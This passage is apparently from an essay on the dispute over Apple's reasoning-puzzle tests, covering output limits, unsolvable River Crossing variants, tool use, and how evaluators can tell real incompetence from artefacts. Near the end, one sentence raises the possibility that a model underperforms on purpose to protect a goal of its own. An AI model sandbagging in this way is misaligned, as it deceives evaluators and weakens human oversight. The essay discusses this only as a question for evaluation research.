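| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 | 0.03% |

The output limit makes 13 disks impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list of moves uses about 4% of it. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model cut its list short with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

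A decision to stop would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an error near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blame the output limit. They put the limit at 13 disks and wrongly write that this is where the models failed. Their point about accumulating errors is better. Even a model that gets 99.99% of its moves right has only a 44% chance of completing 13 disks. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a model whose accuracy per move stays constant will seem to collapse suddenly. At 99% accuracy per move, its success rate drops from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight.

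But the models in the Apple tests fell off faster than that. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time, and stays equally accurate per move, should solve eight disks

$$0.95^{255/31} \approx 66\%$$

of the time. Hardly any of the solutions in Claude's chains of thought were right with eight disks or more. Its accuracy on single moves must have fallen as the puzzles grew. Randomness in the choice of tokens doesn't seem to be the reason, because DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when the software always picked the most probable token.

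The format of the answer may be part of the reason. An entry such as [1, 0, 2] records that disk 1 went from peg 0 to peg 2, but not where the other disks are. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models went straight to the final list without first writing the intermediate positions. They had to reconstruct the current position from all the earlier moves before each new move. In MAKER, the model never had to do this, because every prompt gave the current position.

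The shrinking chains of thought could be a cause of the failures as well as a symptom. Khan and colleagues compare the shrinking to a person sensibly giving up on a hopeless task. Neither they nor the Apple researchers tested why it happens. Requiring the models to write the position after every move would have been an easy way to test whether the shrinking contributes to the failures.

### Handing over the puzzle in pieces

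Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about output length directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, for only the next few moves of the Tower of Hanoi, then started a new request from the position those moves reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks and failed consistently from about eight.

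No single request needed a long answer, so length can't be the whole problem. But dividing the puzzle adds a new difficulty. The usual method for the Tower of Hanoi is recursive: move a smaller stack, move one disk, and move the smaller stack again. Someone who starts halfway through has to work out which smaller stack they are moving, and to which peg, because the arrangement of the disks doesn't show this directly.

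When two copies of the model took turns, they did even worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which models moved one disk at a time by tool call. Software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each legal one, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks themselves. They failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, which suggests that losing track of the disks was not the only reason they failed.

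The models in this experiment got stuck in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated its previous moves about 40% of the time, even though the prompt recorded everything it had done. Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning consists largely of following high-probability patterns.

Their evidence is too limited to support that. They ran each test once, and the two models with access to the software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, did not use a long chain of thought. The long record of moves may also have hurt performance, as a history containing errors did when Sinha and colleagues had models keep running totals. MAKER's prompts left out the history and included a rule for choosing the next move. Losing track of the disks is therefore not the only obstacle, since a model that can see where the disks are still needs a rule it can apply to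 that position.

### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was simpler and more damaging. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three people with six or more pairs of actors and agents, and no solution exists for those puzzles. With room for $k$ people and $N$ pairs, a solution exists only if

$$k \ge 4 \quad\text{or}\quad N \le 2k-1$$

so a boat for three can manage at most five pairs. The scoring counted every attempt at the impossible puzzles as a failure, including any in which the model correctly recognised that there was no solution.

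Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the test to fewer than six pairs. They reply that their main finding stands, because most models already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. That is a fair defence of their results for those models, but not for reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only solvable versions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times each, and it had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The hardest version was five pairs with a boat for three.

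The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same two crossings. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has very few valid solutions and no such simple pattern. The same model could therefore write nearly 200 correct moves of one procedure and fail at 255 moves of another, which is further evidence that length alone didn't cause the Tower of Hanoi failures.

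Khan and colleagues found a different error when they gave River Crossing to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, without tools. After long, faulty attempts, it sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". They report only a handful of conversations, so it's unclear how common this is.

### What newer models do

Given these replies, failures on the impossible river crossings no longer count against any model. The output limit explains failures only at 13 disks or more, and some lists at smaller sizes may have ended early unnecessarily. Most of the failures at eight or nine disks were real failures to carry out the procedure in the required format. They only weakly support a claim about reasoning in general, because the format may have made the task harder and other models did much better on River Crossing.

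*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on a similar set of nine puzzles, arranged in levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but by level four all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had collapsed. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did well throughout, while the other four often failed from level two onward. All the models eventually failed at Checker Jumping, though GPT-5 Pro lasted longest.

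GPT-5 Pro was among the models that collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, which is surprising given how well it did elsewhere. Utsho and colleagues use "collapse" for an attempt that produced no complete, readable solution within the token budget, and "fail" for one that broke the rules. A collapse could therefore mean the model ran out of tokens, so the old objection about output limits may apply to this result.

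They also argue that a model with real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually, while one that relies on shortcuts should collapse abruptly. The table of success rates shows that this distinction fails for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model that follows the algorithm but makes occasional random slips will also collapse when a few disks are added.

The evidence on Blocks World is more favourable to recent models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on a standard version. The model's chain of thought lists the blocks on top of each block it needs and deals with them in turn. Its length grows in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas the chains of thought in the Apple tests got shorter on harder problems.

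### Whether writing a program counts

Lawsen's remaining objection was that models can solve much larger puzzles if they answer with a program. He asked several of the leading models of mid-2025 for a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They were right nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. In Python, such a program can be as short as this:

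```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n == 0: return
    hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
    print(n, start, goal)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

Lawsen takes this to show that the models' reasoning was intact. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could output one from memory.

A correct program is in one way better evidence than a correct list of moves, because it gives the right moves for any number of disks, while the list covers only one. But the program only states the procedure, and the model has not made any of the moves. If the model can write this program but gets move 40 wrong when it has to produce the list itself, it is like Zhang's models, which could explain a multiplication but not complete it. If an interpreter runs the program, the interpreter carries out the procedure,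 not the model.

Shojaee and colleagues compare a model with a code interpreter to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student can integrate. The comparison seems right for a test of execution. But it would be odd to object to an engineer using the same software, because the engineer's employer wants correct integrals and doesn't mind how they are produced.

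Shojaee and colleagues also argue that someone can use tools effectively without understanding the problem. They cite John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. But that person carries out every step by hand. If the argument works, it counts just as much against a model that writes out all 255 moves correctly, so it gives no reason to prefer a test that requires writing out every move.

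Using a tool well can require a competence of its own. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o4-mini a Python interpreter and asked them to solve River Crossing. Both solved puzzles of up to five pairs, usually by having a program search through the possible crossings. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, that search was no longer practical. GPT-4o used a plausible but wrong method and presented the result as a solution. The first method o4-mini tried was also wrong, but it ran a simulation, found the error and switched to a method that worked.

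The interpreter followed instructions equally well in both cases, so the difference came from how the models chose and checked a method. These conversations suggest that o4-mini was better at this. They don't show that o4-mini could have made the crossings without the interpreter, and Khan and colleagues' tests without tools suggest that it couldn't.

An evaluator who suspects that a model has memorised a program can change the puzzle. If disks may only move between neighbouring pegs, for example, moving a stack of $n$ disks from one end peg to the other takes $3^n-1$ moves, and the usual program no longer works. A model that can write a correct program for the new rule probably understands how the method works, but this doesn't show whether it can carry the method out.

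### Getting a model to show what it can do

Researchers use the word "elicitation" for efforts to bring out an ability that a simple test might miss. Putting examples in the prompt takes the least effort, and Lampinen's results show how much it can matter. Researchers can also let the model write more before it answers, give it tools, allow it several attempts, or train it further.

More computation doesn't always help. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models and their plain versions the same total number of tokens, which the plain versions could spend on more attempts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the plain models got at least one attempt right about as often as the reasoning models did. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models stayed ahead, and on the largest ones neither kind succeeded, however many tokens they used. This makes it less likely that a few more attempts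 would have solved the largest puzzles, but it doesn't rule out that a better prompt would have.

Further training is the most powerful method and the hardest to interpret, because it can give the model an ability it didn't have. Yue and colleagues disagree with Wen and colleagues about whether reinforcement learning does this. If a model fails at ten-digit addition, then succeeds after training on 100,000 worked sums, the training may well have taught it to add.

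The amount and content of the training provide some evidence. Suppose the model trains on only 20 two-digit sums, laid out in the format the test requires, and can then add ten-digit numbers. Twenty short sums are very little to learn a general method of carrying from, so the model could probably add already and was failing because of the format. Another check is to give the same training to a weaker model that shows no sign of being able to add. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching addition.

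There is no exact point at which training stops revealing an ability the model already had and starts adding a new one. Whether the difference matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. A company deciding whether to use a model as it stands needs to know what it can do without more training. Someone worried about misuse needs to know what the model could do after a small amount of further training, so the difference hardly matters to them.

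A model may also perform badly on purpose if training has led it to pursue a goal that a high score would put at risk, and ordinary prompting may not reveal this.

### When to believe a failure

*beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against overlooking mundane explanations for a test result in favour of the grand hypothesis under test. When a model fails a procedure, an evaluator can first check that the problem has a solution and that the scoring accepts every correct one. The next check is whether the output is an attempt at the procedure, rather than a refusal or an answer to a different question. Finally, the evaluator can check that the model had enough room for the working and the answer.

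The next step is to test the auxiliary demands separately. If an evaluator suspects that a model fails at long addition because it can't follow the answer format, the evaluator can ask for short sums in the same format. If the model gets those right, the format alone doesn't explain the failure. Similarly, for the Tower of Hanoi, the evaluator can give the model single positions and ask for the next move.

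A failure also has to be repeated to show that a model's success rate is low. If a model fails all of 25 independent attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 11%. With ten failed attempts, that upper bound is 26%. With a single failed attempt, as in Su and colleagues' experiment, it is 95%, so the result rules out almost nothing.

Repeated failure is good evidence of incompetence when the problem is solvable, the model genuinely attempts it with enough room and clear instructions, the model can handle the test's other demands, and the evaluator has seriously tried to elicit success. The evidence applies to procedures of that length, with the tools and written working that the evaluator allowed. The Apple tests are therefore good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't reliably write out the moves for ten disks in a single answer. They are much weaker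 evidence that it couldn't carry out the procedure at all, because nobody had tried giving it the position and a simple rule before each move.
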